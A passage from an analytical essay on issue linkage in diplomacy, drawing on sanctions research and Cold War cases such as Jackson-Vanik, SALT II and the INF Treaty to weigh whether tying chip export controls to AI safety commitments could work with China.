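A target that resists pressure can also look for another supplier or make the product itself. After the United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, the country built up its own arms industry and was exporting weapons within a few years. A target may start looking for alternatives as soon as it fears a cutoff.

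In the earlier example, B refused any package once it valued foreign chips at less than 2. If that value starts at 5 and falls by 1 each year as B's domestic chips improve, A has three years to reach a deal. Lifting the controls later may not restore A's leverage, because B has already paid for its factories and trained its engineers.

A better reputation for keeping promises would not restore leverage that A has lost this way. It might slow the loss if it convinced B that its access was safe, but a government that has been cut off once has good reason to insure itself against a second cutoff. If B can replace the good, A has to bargain early, because a control kept for years in the hope of a better offer may lose its bargaining value before that offer comes.

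### What survey respondents can tell us about leaders

Both experiments asked Americans how to respond to Chinese pressure, but a negotiator in Washington needs to know how Chinese leaders would respond to American pressure. Dafoe and colleagues report similar results from several pilot studies, including one in China. Still, generalizing from ordinary citizens to leaders is harder than generalizing from one country to another.

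Because each person read a randomly assigned version, the experiments give good evidence that a fatal collision or a broken promise can change people's views. They give much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a real crisis, because respondents answered within minutes, did not face the consequences of a war, and had no advisers to argue with. Negotiations on AI safety would take months or years, which leaves time for anger to fade or for new insults to revive it.

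Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that experienced decision-makers are more patient than the public and better at considering an opponent's point of view. They infer that political leaders should care at least as much as the public about whether pressure will stop, since that question is about the future. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but those respondents were still private citizens, without an official's secret briefings or responsibility for the outcome.

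The same patience may make leaders less easily provoked. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted his commanders' pressure to strike back and offered a deal, which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted. The survey respondents' reaction to the plane in their story would have poorly predicted Kennedy's response.

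Public anger can still limit a leader's choices. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw on two survey experiments and other evidence on China to argue that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Chinese officials who condemn chip controls as bullying may therefore face more disapproval if they later compromise. But leaders also have ways to calm the public. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Johnston studied several of them, including appealing to the country's peaceful identity and reminding people that conflict would harm its development. They note evidence that Chinese leaders prefer to keep their options open in a crisis.

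### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Experiments of this kind measure attitudes. Researchers who want to know whether linkage changes what governments sign have to compare real negotiations, including those that failed. Collections of treaties leave out the failures, so researchers who rely on them alone cannot tell whether linkage made agreement more likely.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) tests whether governments that offered trade benefits during alliance talks were more likely to form an alliance. Poast added records of failed European talks to an existing database of alliance treaties. Because trade offers were not random, he used matching to compare talks that included an offer with talks that did not but were similar in other measured respects. According to the dissertation in which he first developed the test, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36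 percentage points between 1860 and 1945, which would turn a 40% chance into a 76% chance, for example.

This is a large effect. The figure covers only alliance talks from 1860 on, though the dissertation's records go back to 1815.

Poast also looked at whether linked agreements last. He studied buffer states, countries that lie between two rivals that have recently fought each other. Other governments hesitate to ally with them because they are likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than buffer states in other alliances, and their allies less often broke the terms for their own advantage. This fits the theory that one agreement can help enforce another, but governments may also have written trade provisions mainly into alliances they already meant to keep.

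Evidence from trade talks suggests that linkage can also lead to agreement by changing domestic politics. Farmers in Japan and Europe had long blocked cuts in agricultural protection. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999 and found that both opened their farm markets more when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) had attributed this effect to lobbying by groups outside farming, which have a reason to campaign for farm concessions when the talks also cover their interests.

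In the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s, negotiators made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods but treated agriculture as a side issue, without firmly linking the two. Schoppa, reviewing Davis's later book, *Agricultural Trade*, recalls that Europe refused to change its farm policy and that Japan kept quotas on goods from rice to canned pineapples. A link between chips and AI safety could work as Davis describes only if some influential group in China wanted American chips badly enough to press for safety commitments.

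Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, describes the wider evidence on linkage as mixed and cites work by Michael Tomz, who found little support for the idea that creditors make countries repay their debts by threatening their trade.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the favourable results apply to rivals. A government that seeks an alliance usually wants its partner to be strong, so it benefits when trade makes the partner richer, whereas a rival may count the same gain as a loss. The European governments in Poast's test were offering a benefit, but Washington would be offering to remove a restriction it had imposed itself, which invites the doubts and resentment described above. Japan and the European Union negotiated with the United States under shared trade rules, and Davis found that such institutions made the link more credible. No comparable institution links chip exports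 to AI safety. These studies show that linkage can help governments agree when they already have reasons to cooperate, but they do not establish whether it works between rivals.

### How often sanctions succeed

Research on sanctions covers more rivals, but scholars disagree about what it shows. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about 34%. Robert Pape reexamined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only 5, lowering the success rate to about 4%. Of the other 35, he concluded that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18, that 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and that 3 were too unclear to classify. In the remaining 8, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession.

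Most of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Hufbauer and his co-authors scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called any result of 9 or more a success. A case could therefore count even if the sender got only part of what it wanted and also used other means. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force, so he didn't credit them with an outcome that force explained better. Elliott objected that governments usually combine sanctions with other measures, and that Pape's test left out what sanctions contributed to the combination.

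Pape's standard is too strict for AI safety in one respect, because nobody proposes chip controls as a substitute for invading China, and even a partial contribution to an agreement on incident alerts would be worth having. But his criticism matters if supporters of pressure treat 34% as the chance that export controls alone would produce a concession. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his co-authors, now with Barbara Oegg, again reported a success rate of 34%, this time for 204 cases. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sender wanted only a modest change in policy, and much less often when its aims were more ambitious. Friends also conceded more often than adversaries, in line with Drezner's theory. An alert channel would be a modest aim, which favors success, but China is an adversary, which makes success less likely.

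### Why governments link when they do

All these success rates are subject to selection bias because governments choose when to link issues, and their reasons for doing so also affect the chance of a deal. If they try linkage only after simpler methods have failed, linked negotiations will be unusually hard.

An invented example shows how misleading the raw rates can be. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones. Without linkage, 80% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones end in agreement. Linkage raises both rates by 20 percentage points, to 100% and 40%. Governments link the issues in 10 of the easy disputes and 90 of the hard ones.

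| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 10 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 46 of 100 |
| Not linked | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74 of 100 |

Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that linkage lowers the chance of agreement by 28 points, although it raises the chance by 20 points in every dispute. Linkage can also look more effective than it is if governments link issues mainly when they expect the other side to accept. Matching, the method Poast used, corrects for differences that researchers can measure, such as the relative strength of the two countries, but not for a negotiator's private sense that a deal is close.

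Sanctions data can also miss concessions, because a target willing to give way may do so when threatened, before anyone imposes sanctions. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that threats did win concessions of this kind.

President Richard Nixon's textile negotiations with Japan show how selection works inside a government. The textile industry in the American South had supported Nixon in 1968, and in return he wanted Japan to limit its textile exports. His economic advisers and the State Department opposed the idea. Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa, the island prefecture that American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly promised to get it back, but Japanese textile exporters were an important part of his coalition. According to Musgrave's reconstruction from White House records, Nixon linked the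 two issues around May 1969, after the National Security Council had concluded that seeking further one-sided concessions on either was fruitless.

Nixon got his textile limits, but the dispute took nearly three years. Kei Wakaizumi, Sato's secret negotiator, later called the process an "act of historic folly". Nixon had chosen linkage because an easier route wasn't available. A researcher who compared this case with trade disputes that governments had settled quickly without linkage might therefore blame linkage for delay and damage that could have come from the difficulty of the dispute itself.

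Cheap exports from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also threatened the American textile industry, and Musgrave argues that Washington had similar leverage. People inside and outside the administration urged Nixon to use it. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, refused and kept security and trade separate.

Musgrave attributes the difference to the president's control of the agenda. In his model, a president proposes a policy that either Congress or a foreign government can veto. Suppose the foreign government wants 0 on each of two issues, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.5. Policy stands at 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second. Congress blocks any reduction in the first, and the foreign government blocks any increase in the second. If the president offers 0.5 on both as a package, Congress and the foreign government each give up 0.25 on one issue and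 gain 0.25 on the other. Musgrave assumes that losses grow disproportionately as policy moves further from what a player wants, so both prefer the package to deadlock, and the president gets what he wanted on both issues.

A president can also refuse to link issues when a link would not serve him, and Musgrave suggests that this may be the more important power. Nixon chose where to try linkage based on his own interests, so the four textile disputes are not a simple test of whether it works. The agreement with Japan gives little indication of what the same pressure would have achieved with Taiwan.

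## Trade, emigration and arms talks with the Soviet Union, 1969 to 1980

Nixon's link between textiles and Okinawa put pressure on an ally. With the Soviet Union, he tried a much broader form of linkage. On 4 February 1969, two weeks after taking office, he sent identical letters to his secretaries of defence and state. He wrote that "the great issues are fundamentally interrelated" and that Moscow could not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. The State Department's Office of the Historian published the text in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*.

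His example was the proposed talks on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear warheads. Moscow was pressing for the talks to begin. Nixon wanted their timing to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in Paris, where American and North Vietnamese negotiators were meeting. He also wanted to keep open, at least in public, the possibility of having no arms talks at all.

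President Johnson's administration had instead pursued agreement wherever the two sides shared an interest, and tried to keep disputes elsewhere from interfering. Nixon thought this let Moscow use arms talks as a "safety valve". In August 1968, Johnson quickly agreed to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, because he expected to fix the date of a summit, but Dobrynin had come to tell him that Soviet troops were invading Czechoslovakia.

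Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters on 6 February. He could think of hardly any incident in the previous twenty years in which the balance of arms had raised the danger of war, but he could think of many that arose from political conflicts. An arms agreement on its own might make such conflicts safer to pursue without ending them. This is an argument for substantive linkage, since it treats arms and politics as parts of one problem. But Washington was also holding back arms talks, which Moscow wanted, in the hope of getting help on Vietnam. That part of the policy was tactical, because the two governments could reach an agreement on missiles without settling the war.

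Nixon thought "bilateral and practical matters" such as scientific exchanges might well be kept apart from other disputes. He never made clear how firmly the larger issues were linked. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on political questions was not "a condition" of progress on arms. Nine days later he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, the same thing, but added that he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create "a sort of euphoria of peace". This vagueness spared Nixon from making a public demand he would have had to retreat from. It also left Soviet leaders to guess how much help would be enough, and on which issue.

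### What Washington obtained by 1972

Delaying the arms talks achieved little. Washington said in June 1969 that it was ready to start, Moscow took until October to agree, and the delegations met in Helsinki in November. By then Moscow had given Nixon no decisive help on Vietnam. Meanwhile, both sides had kept developing their weapons, and the United States was testing missiles that could each carry several warheads. The 1972 agreements did not restrict such missiles. A government that delays talks on a fast-moving technology to gain leverage may have more to limit when the talks begin.

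The negotiations over Berlin went better. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and Moscow had repeatedly used its exposed position to put pressure on the West. In September 1971 the Soviet Union agreed with the United States, Britain and France that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would be unimpeded. Kissinger had been discussing Berlin, the arms talks and a possible summit with Dobrynin through the same private channel. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIII, Soviet Union* groups its documents from January to April 1971 under a single heading that covers all three.

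Historians disagree about how much this linkage achieved. In his memoirs Kissinger claimed success for keeping the Berlin talks and the arms talks moving together. Sceptics give more credit to West Germany. In 1970 Chancellor Willy Brandt signed a treaty with Moscow that accepted Europe's post-war borders. Soviet leaders badly wanted that acceptance, but Brandt's government would not have the treaty ratified until there was a satisfactory settlement on Berlin. Moscow also had reason to improve relations with the West after July 1971, when Nixon announced that he would visit China, by then a Soviet rival.

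Bonn's link was the more precise of the two because it tied one treaty that Moscow wanted to one settlement that West Germany wanted, and both concerned Germany's future. It is therefore the more likely cause of the Soviet concessions on Berlin, though Kissinger's channel probably helped the parties reach terms. His use of a single channel shows that he handled the issues together, but a concession that Moscow would otherwise have refused would be stronger evidence that linkage worked.

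Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 and signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A trade agreement followed in October. Washington promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, and Moscow agreed to settle its debts for American supplies in the Second World War. Moscow would owe the fourth and later debt payments only after it received the normal tariffs. Kissinger later described economic ties as an incentive for "responsible and restrained international conduct".

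Nixon got much less than he wanted on Vietnam. He had told de Gaulle that 85% of North Vietnam's weapons came from the Soviet Union, and he told congressional leaders that the problem would no longer require American intervention if Soviet aid stopped. The aid continued, partly because Moscow was competing with China for influence among communist governments and could not easily abandon Hanoi, as Nixon recognised. Soviet leaders apparently valued their standing in that contest more than arms talks and trade.

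The Soviet leaders did make one choice in Washington's favour. On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and two weeks later they received him in Moscow as planned. Defenders of linkage can reasonably argue that Moscow had too much at stake in the summit to cancel it. But going ahead with the summit was a much smaller concession than cutting off North Vietnam, and the prospect of agreements with Washington was enough to secure only the smaller one.

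### Normal tariffs for free emigration

Nixon could not grant normal tariffs without Congress, and many of its members wanted a different concession, freer emigration, in return. In 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated emigrants, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to withhold normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate or charged more than a nominal fee for it. The House passed the amendment in December 1973.

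Kissinger, by then secretary of state, preferred to raise emigration quietly. At a hearing on 3 December 1974, he said it had risen from 400 in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973, at least partly because the administration had worked privately while relations improved (Senate Finance Committee, *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974*, 1974). He feared that a formal demand between governments would reduce emigration and damage relations.

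But the administration needed the trade bill, so from April 1974 Kissinger sought a compromise with Jackson and two other senators. He asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to explain Soviet emigration practice, and used the answers in a letter to Jackson dated 18 October. Kissinger wrote that Moscow would not punish people for applying to leave, would process applications without discrimination, and would keep the diploma tax suspended. He added his own assumption that emigration would rise from its 1973 level to match the number of applicants.

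Jackson replied by letter the same day, saying he would treat 60,000 exit visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance". That was well over one and a half times the number who had left in 1973, the highest year so far. Jackson then published both letters.

In return, Congress would let the president waive the restrictions for 18 months, after which he could seek one-year extensions that either house could block. To use the waiver, the president had to report that he had received assurances about the other country's emigration practices. Kissinger told the senators that Soviet officials had never stated the interpretations in Jackson's letter or committed to a number, and that Moscow would repudiate any claim of a formal agreement. The compromise therefore depended on incompatible conditions, since Congress insisted on having the Soviet assurances in writing and Moscow would tolerate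 them only as long as it could deny having given them.

Gromyko had already denied them in a letter he gave Kissinger on 26 October. He complained that the exchange with Jackson distorted the Soviet position, and insisted that emigration was an internal matter and that the number of people wishing to leave was falling. Kissinger did not mention this letter at the December hearing (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*). The Soviet news agency Tass published it on 18 December, five days after the Senate had passed the trade bill without knowing that the Soviet side had rejected the bargain in writing.

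### The cap on credits

Congress was also reducing what Moscow would receive. A separate bill barred the Export-Import Bank, the government bank that finances American exports, from lending the Soviet Union more than $300 million in new loans over four years without congressional approval. According to the Senate Finance Committee, the Soviet Union had obtained $851.2 million in American loans and credits in a single recent year. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over* reported that Moscow had expected up to $8 billion. The cap was less than 4% of that sum. Normal tariffs were a poor substitute for the loans, because the Soviet Union sold the United States mainly raw materials, on which tariffs were already low.

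Dobrynin (1974), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, recorded a breakfast with Kissinger on the day Tass published Gromyko's letter. Kissinger was furious about the publication until Dobrynin turned to the credit cap. Dobrynin told him that under the 1972 policy the Soviet Union could at least apply for credits without a special limit, whereas the new law would allow it $75 million a year, "next to nothing" for two such large countries. Kissinger said he had not known of the provision. He telephoned his deputy, who confirmed it, and then called President Gerald Ford and urged him to threaten a veto. Ford signed the bill in January. The account is Dobrynin's alone, and an ambassador has reason to show his superiors that he argued well, but it fits with how Kissinger publicly described the cap, as an important factor in what followed.

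On 10 January 1975, a week after Ford signed the trade act, Moscow told Washington that it would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force. Kissinger announced the decision at a news conference on 14 January (Ford Library, 1975). The Soviet government objected that the agreement had promised normal tariffs without conditions and that the new law interfered in its domestic affairs. It also said it would repudiate any American statement that it had given assurances about emigration.

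In terms of the bargaining models, Congress had demanded more of Soviet leaders while offering them less. They would have had to accept a public humiliation and perhaps a large increase in emigration, in return for small credits and a tariff concession that might lapse after 18 months. Which part of the package was decisive is less clear. When one of Jackson's aides later suggested raising the credit cap to $1 billion, Kissinger doubted that this would satisfy Moscow while the rest of the law stood, and Dobrynin confirmed that it would not. The Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal, quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed*, blamed opponents of détente inside the Soviet leadership. Still, the cap was a mistake even by the standards of those who favoured linkage, because it removed much of the reward for compliance.

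Neither government let the quarrel over trade spread to arms control. Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second strategic arms treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, and negotiators were due to resume work in Geneva in January, according to the Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974). Brezhnev sent word that the two sides should press on with everything else. Kissinger had devised the policy of linkage, but he agreed to keep the arms talks separate from the trade dispute. He told Dobrynin that he would not say so too plainly in public. According to Dobrynin (1975), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, Kissinger wanted Congress to worry for a few weeks that it had endangered the whole relationship.

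### Who left, and why

The table adds together the numbers of Jews and their relatives who went to Israel and to the United States, as given in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021).

| Year | To Israel (thousands) | To the United States (thousands) | Total (thousands) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 13.1 | Berlin agreement |
| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.25 | 31.7 | Arms and trade agreements; diploma tax |
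| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 | Moscow suspends the tax; House passes the amendment |
| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 | Amendment becomes law; Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 | Second strategic arms treaty signed |

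Other counts differ somewhat. The American Jewish Year Book (1977), for example, gives 32,049 arrivals in Vienna, the main transit point, for 1973. But the pattern is still a steep rise, a fall of more than 60% between 1973 and 1975, and a higher peak in 1979.

Emigration had grown enormously under quiet diplomacy, but by 1975, the amendment's first year in force, it had fallen back to its 1971 level. Critics of the amendment point to this fall, but most of it came in 1974, before the amendment became law, which weakens their argument. Kissinger told the Senate that he could only speculate about the cause. Fewer people may have wanted to go to Israel after the war of October 1973, or Moscow may have been reacting to Washington's failure to deliver the tariffs it had promised in 1972.

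The figure for 1975 is also a poor test because the administration may have asked Moscow to withhold the increase in emigration that Congress was seeking through trade restrictions. According to Dobrynin, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow on 15 January not to increase emigration for the time being. They said an increase would encourage the opponents of détente, whereas a steady level would show that Moscow did not connect emigration with trade, which the White House could use to get the law changed.

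The best evidence for the amendment comes from the years when it was still a threat. On 20 March 1973 Brezhnev called a closed session of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, in response to the proposal, as The Forward reported when a transcript became available. Moscow suspended the diploma tax that year. Kissinger credited his private diplomacy for the suspension, but he could also warn Soviet leaders that a hostile Congress would act if they did not.

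*Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, extends the argument to later years, holding that emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, first in 1978 and 1979 and again under Mikhail Gorbachev, when 213,042 Jews left in 1990 alone. Jackson also defended the law on principle and rejected any suggestion that Washington should weaken it after the Soviet refusal. He regarded free emigration as part of détente, so in his view the loss of a trade agreement did not prove him wrong.

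But Moscow hoped for trade benefits in the same years that its relations with Washington were generally improving, so the defenders and Kissinger would both predict the peaks in emigration. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet leaders wanted the arms treaty as well as normal tariffs. Under Gorbachev they were also relaxing many other controls on their citizens. The record does fit a more limited claim, that Moscow let more people go when it expected something in return. Shindler observed in *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate* (1976) that departures had exceeded 30,000 a year while détente was still under negotiation, and that the authorities had since held them at about 14,000. The amendment had helped give Moscow a reason to bargain in 1973. Once Moscow had refused the terms, it had little to gain from letting more people leave until a new bargain seemed possible.

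### The arms treaty in the Senate

President Jimmy Carter did not want the second strategic arms treaty to depend on Soviet behaviour elsewhere. After Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia, he said in March 1978 that his government was not initiating any linkage, but that Soviet conduct would make a treaty harder to ratify. He and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers, and limited how many missiles could carry several warheads.

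Ratification required two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block the treaty for any reason. At the end of August Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church supported the treaty, but he faced a difficult election in Idaho, and he said the Senate would not ratify while the brigade remained. Carter then made his own position worse by declaring the situation unacceptable.

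The brigade had about two to three thousand men and no means of attacking the United States. A review of old intelligence showed that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the early 1960s. Moscow therefore saw no reason to remove them, and some Soviet officials suspected that Washington had invented the crisis. On 1 October Carter backed away from his demand and accepted Soviet assurances that the unit would not threaten anyone. He announced closer surveillance of Cuba and asked the Senate to judge the treaty on its merits. By then the treaty had lost a month of debate and some of its support.

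The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the SALT II treaty in November 1979 by only nine votes to six. Many opponents objected to the treaty itself, because it left the Soviet Union with larger missiles and because they doubted that Washington could verify compliance. It might have failed even without the dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba. But in late December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

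The invasion of Afghanistan was far more serious than the brigade, and Carter himself chose to punish it, restricting grain sales among other measures. He still thought the treaty was good for American security and did not want to give it up, but he no longer had the votes to ratify it. Nixon had at least been able to decide when his arms talks would start and what he would ask for in return. Carter could not name a Soviet concession that would secure ratification, because he had no power to bind the senators who could block it. The same difficulty arose over emigration. Moscow let more Jews leave in 1979 than in any earlier year, but it obtained neither normal tariffs nor a ratified treaty.

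Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union was already slowing before the invasion of Afghanistan. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* cites an American advocacy group that inferred from the monthly figures that Soviet leaders had decided in the summer of 1979 to reduce emigration. The total fell to 21,500 in 1980 and to 2,700 in 1982.

The arms limits outlasted the political bargain around them. Each government said it would respect the unratified treaty as long as the other did, and the United States stayed within the treaty's main ceilings until late 1986.

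## Missile cuts tied to missile defence, 1985 to 1991

Washington usually tied arms control to other issues in the 1970s, but in the 1980s Moscow made one part of arms control depend on another. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, the Soviet Union came to insist that it would cut its missiles only if the United States limited its work on missile defence. Gorbachev dropped this condition for one class of missiles in 1987 and for another in 1989, and a treaty followed each time.

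### Missiles and the shield against them

The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva in March 1985 on three subjects. One was intermediate-range missiles, which could strike targets across Europe. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new one, the SS-20, since the 1970s, and in late 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote Gorbachev calling the Pershings "a gun pressed to our temple".

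The talks also covered strategic weapons and missile defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield that might include weapons in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences, but the two sides disagreed about which tests it allowed.

Strategic weapons and defences are connected in substance. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has no defence. If both halve their arsenals, the country can still strike with 500. If the rival then builds a shield that stops four warheads in five, only 100 get through, and the country will want to reverse its cuts.

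American officials had once worried about missile defences too. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's account of a lunch in January 1964 at which the head of the American arms control agency suggested that neither country build a large missile defence. Soviet leaders at the time thought defence moral and offence immoral. Twenty years later, the American government favoured missile defence and the Soviet government opposed it.

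The argument is weaker for intermediate-range missiles. The SS-20s threatened Europe and Asia, so a missile defence protecting American cities would hardly have changed how many SS-20s Moscow needed.

### The collapse at Reykjavik

On 8 October 1986, three days before he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the arms race was overloading the Soviet economy and that he needed a breakthrough. Gromyko, by then head of state, called the deployment of the SS-20 "a major error in our European policy", according to a record from Der Spiegel reproduced in National Review.

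Gorbachev therefore brought large concessions to Reykjavik. He stopped insisting that British and French missiles count towards the Western total, and the two sides agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. Earlier in 1986 he had indicated that such an agreement could stand alone, but now he made it part of a package with strategic weapons and SDI.

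The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, a Soviet record, opens with the last American offer. Both countries would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate their remaining offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. After the ten years, either country could deploy missile defences.

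Gorbachev asked why the second stage left out bombers. The omission mattered because, as Nazarkin explains, the Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States had the advantage in bombers and had air bases close to Soviet territory. Reagan then asked whether they might eliminate all nuclear explosive devices, including battlefield weapons. Gorbachev said they could, and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, replied, "Then let's do it."

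They still disagreed about one word, "laboratory". Gorbachev wanted the text to confine SDI research and testing to the laboratory for the ten years. Otherwise, he argued, the United States could test a shield in space while the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles the shield was meant to stop. Reagan answered that some experiments had to take place outside a laboratory, and that the defence was insurance against "nuclear maniacs" or anyone rebuilding missiles after both sides had scrapped theirs.

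Each leader also said that accepting the other's wording would bring him criticism at home. Reagan said his critics would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people. Gorbachev said that in Moscow they would call him a fool if he let the United States test SDI in space. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan would ban such tests, and Reagan refused. "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted by the writer Christopher Klein.

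The American memorandum of the meeting also shows the talks breaking down over whether to limit missile defence tests to the laboratory. The State Department prepared two versions of the memorandum. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* calls this unusual and a possible sign that officials worried about how others would interpret the summit. Both governments had an interest in showing that the other had refused.

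Dropping the word probably would not have led to the abolition of nuclear weapons. By 30 October Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, according to Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive. But the American military opposed abolishing even ballistic missiles alone, and produced huge estimates of what the United States would have to spend on conventional forces to replace them. In February 1987, members of an American delegation to Moscow, including Kissinger, told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, that Congress would never have ratified such an agreement.

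The terms for Europe were much closer to being workable for both governments, but they lapsed with the rest because Gorbachev had made the package all or nothing.

### Why Moscow untied the package

The same delegation told Akhromeyev that further progress would require negotiating the issues separately (National Security Archive, 2019). On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made a similar case in a memorandum, based mainly on American politics. He argued that the Republican right was strong, a presidential election was approaching, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan. In his view, if Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty while Reagan was in office, he first needed a quick agreement on something smaller.

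The Politburo met the next day, and its discussion, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, shows several motives. The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing after a long moratorium, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said it had to compensate with something. Gorbachev wanted to use public opinion to pressure the United States, and to bypass the negotiators and go straight to the Reagan administration. He also asked whether he could "sell" the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were still fighting. Dobrynin said this would not work because the Americans wanted neither.

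When a colleague asked what the Soviet Union would lose by taking the SS-20s out of the package, Gorbachev replied that it needed them "to delay the deployment of SDI". The link was tactical, since he described the missiles as a means of pressure on another issue. By the end of the meeting he had decided to drop the link, and he announced the decision on 28 February.

Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by then, partly because Soviet scientists told him it was technically unworkable. His remark to the Politburo two days before the announcement suggests that some of the fear remained. But he had less reason to keep the missiles. In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he recalled that the leadership had come to see their deployment as a mistake. Giving them up would also get the Pershings removed.

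The Americans responded with a draft treaty on 4 March, four days after the announcement, according to a negotiating history that the CIA released. Once Moscow had dropped its demand about SDI, though, Washington asked for more than it had accepted at Reykjavik. In Moscow in April, Shultz pressed to include shorter-range missiles, among them a new Soviet model called the Oka. Gorbachev agreed to include the Oka even though the Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the 500 at which the treaty would begin to apply.

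Gorbachev made this concession without his military. Akhromeyev, who opposed it, normally attended such talks, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze brought him in only after settling the matter. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May, after a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Savranskaya and Blanton later found documents that complicate the generals' complaint, since Soviet officials knew that the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres and proposed not to tell the Americans.

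Moscow also gave up the 100 warheads it would have kept in Asia, and accepted intrusive inspections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range) and the United States destroyed 846 (677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range).

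### Long-range missiles and the second untying

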